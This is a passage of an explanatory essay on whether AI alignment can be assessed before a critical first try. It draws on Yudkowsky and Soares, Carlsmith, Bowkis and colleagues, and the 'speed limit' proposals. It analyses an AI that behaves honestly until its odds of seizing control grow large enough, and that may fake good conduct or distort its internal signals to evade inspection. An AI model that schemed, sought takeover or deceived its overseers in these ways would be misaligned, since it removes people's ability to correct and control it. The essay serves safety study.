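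The other remedy that Bowkis and colleagues examine is scalable oversight, which can break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the parts may still be hard. For instance, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next agent. Breaking up the task helps as long as each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

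Someone then has to combine the parts. Debate usually treats an answer as a chain of deductions, so a judge can reject it after finding one faulty step. In a safety assessment, however, each part gives a probability, and the five tests show how wrong the combined probability can be when people misjudge the correlations.

Researchers could measure some of these problems now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research projects that people finished after the agents' training cutoff, so that the testers know the right answers but the agents don't. In another proposed experiment, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. Experiments like these could show which errors reviewers miss, at least for agents as capable as today's.

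### The first try that counts

Interpreting the evidence perfectly might not be enough if it comes from the wrong conditions. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to align an AI before it can kill everyone or resist being aligned, and that the alignment must still hold afterwards. People can learn from a method that fails before that point, but they may not get another chance if it fails afterwards.

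The supplement compares this with making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country. People could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still deny him the job. As the real dictator, he could also order an army to intimidate parliament, which he couldn't do in the test. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

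Developers could test a weaker AI by trying to convince it that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is less capable than one that could really take over, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. A good theory of how AIs think could help developers predict what a model would do with a real opportunity. But nobody would have tested the theory in those conditions, and the successor might think differently from earlier models.

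A plan to correct mistakes later can also fail. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and engineers never regained contact. An AI's willingness to accept retraining is much like that antenna, because developers can repair other faults only while the AI remains willing.

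### How consequentialism hides the change

The argument is strongest for an AI that chooses by outcomes, because its chance of success is one of the things it weighs. Take an AI that values honest work on a project at 0.6. Suppose that seizing permanent control of the approval committee would be worth 10 to it, and that a failed attempt would be worth −2. If the chance of success is *q*, an attempt is worth

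10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 2

which is more than 0.6 only when *q* is above about 22%.

Suppose six successive generations of AI have chances of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 10% and 20% of seizing control if they try. All six work honestly, just as they would if they had a firm preference against doing so. The seventh has a 30% chance and makes the attempt. Ability grew steadily across the generations and preferences stayed the same, but the developers saw no worrying trend in behaviour before the attempt.

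Habits such as flattering users don't depend on a rare opportunity, so developers can learn much more about them from weaker systems than about a strategy that makes sense only for a strong system.

A consequentialist AI might also reveal itself by acting too early. If it expected its developers to retrain it soon whatever it did, the penalty for failure would be smaller. With no penalty, it would try whenever *q* was above 6%. The fifth generation, with a 10% chance of success, would then try and probably fail, giving people a usable warning.

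### Checking the work and the worker

Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate both an AI's output and the process that produced it. To decide whether to trust a string theory textbook, for example, a reader could check the equations or ask whether the professors who wrote it are competent and careful. A reader who can't follow the equations has to rely more on their assessment of the professors.

For an AI, evidence about the process comes from studying how its behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another and from inspecting its internal workings. Developers could also train an AI to imitate a trusted alignment researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, and test whether it still acts like Bob on unfamiliar tasks. If it did so reliably, people would have a reason to trust its work where they couldn't check it. Training by imitation would avoid some of the dangers of rewarding success, but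 it isn't yet known whether this approach would work or whether there are enough examples of Bob's work to train on.

Evidence about the process is especially valuable if its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. It could then serve as the sixth test in the table. Internal inspection might find an AI estimating its chances of seizing control while they are still too low for it to act. But if researchers based inspection and the other tests on the same mistaken idea of what scheming looks like, they would share a flaw. Carlsmith also warns that a schemer might be able to distort its internal signals as well as its behaviour.

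Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment needs conceptual judgement, but is cautiously optimistic that people won't need major conceptual advances to assess the first AI that can do alignment research at an expert level. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident even about these early assessments, because small choices about what to test and how to read the results can affect the final estimate.

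*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds to the demand that alignment work the first time by proposing four steps. First, developers get an AI to follow instructions where it can't do serious harm. Second, they make sure it isn't faking this. Third, they study how its behaviour generalises until they have good reason to trust it in the dangerous situations it will face. Fourth, they write instructions that rule out harmful behaviour in those situations. The essay adds that if a few copies went rogue, the others could help stop them. This is less reassuring for a consequentialist system, because copies with the same preferences and the same opportunity would probably make the same choice.

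### What weaker systems can teach

A reader of the *Irretrievability* essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" before the critical try. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly argues that if an early human-level AI is misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal the problem in time.

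*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for discussing accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. It adds that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single fatal threshold. A commenter replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them, and that methods still have to work across that gap.

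Yudkowsky doesn't claim that earlier experiments are useless. *Irretrievability* discusses the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA's engineers had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics very well. The most likely cause of the loss was a valve that leaked fuel vapour during 11 months in space, and no test on Earth could fully reproduce those conditions. The engineers knew enough to get the probe almost all the way to Mars, and Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well.

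Another commenter on the essay points out that the disagreement is therefore about how much carries over. Spacecraft examples can't show how much does for AI. One useful experiment would keep a model's ability fixed and vary its estimate of its chance of getting away with cheating. If the model cheats more as that estimate rises, its good conduct at low estimates is poor evidence of how a stronger successor would behave. If it stays honest even when the estimate is close to certainty, that is better evidence of an action-based preference, though only for stakes the developers can safely simulate.

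### If capability research speeds up more

Such experiments take time, and AI may speed them up less than it speeds up capability research. Bowkis and colleagues explain that capability researchers can usually measure the property they want, so they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can measure only proxies for the result they care about. Companies can also eventually tell from revenue whether a more capable product is useful, but they have no comparable measure of whether it is aligned. AI could therefore automate capability research sooner than alignment research.

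Carlsmith finds some comfort in the problems that alignment and capability research share. An AI that cheats on coding tasks or flatters its users is a nuisance to capability researchers too, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these faults. But the fixes might come too late, and they might not work for the most conceptual parts of alignment.

Suppose each new generation would take people a year to build and a year to align. If AI makes capability research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, the next system is ready in 37 days, but aligning it takes 122. Unless someone delays the system, developers will have done less than a third of the alignment work when it is ready.

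Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI improving AI. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

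The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the idea of a waiting period. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this could grow over time.

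If work on the next system stopped during a waiting period, the wait would add directly to the 37 days in the example. Alignment researchers would have 51 days with a 14-day wait and 97 with a 60-day wait, both too few, and 127 with a 90-day wait, which is just enough. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that capability research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They estimate that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

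Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates use models from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses how uncertain they are. Lifland wants a longer wait and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short.

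How much a wait helps also depends on how developers use it. They could run 20 three-day tests one after another in 60 days, and four in 14 days. But 20 tests with the same flaw would add little, so developers would do better to spend some of the time finding a different kind of test.

The proposed rule restricts only capabilities work, so developers who trusted the new model enough could use it for alignment research during the wait and give that research a head start. They would need a way to tell the two kinds of work apart, which may be difficult because, as Leike observed in 2022, the day-to-day experiments are much alike.
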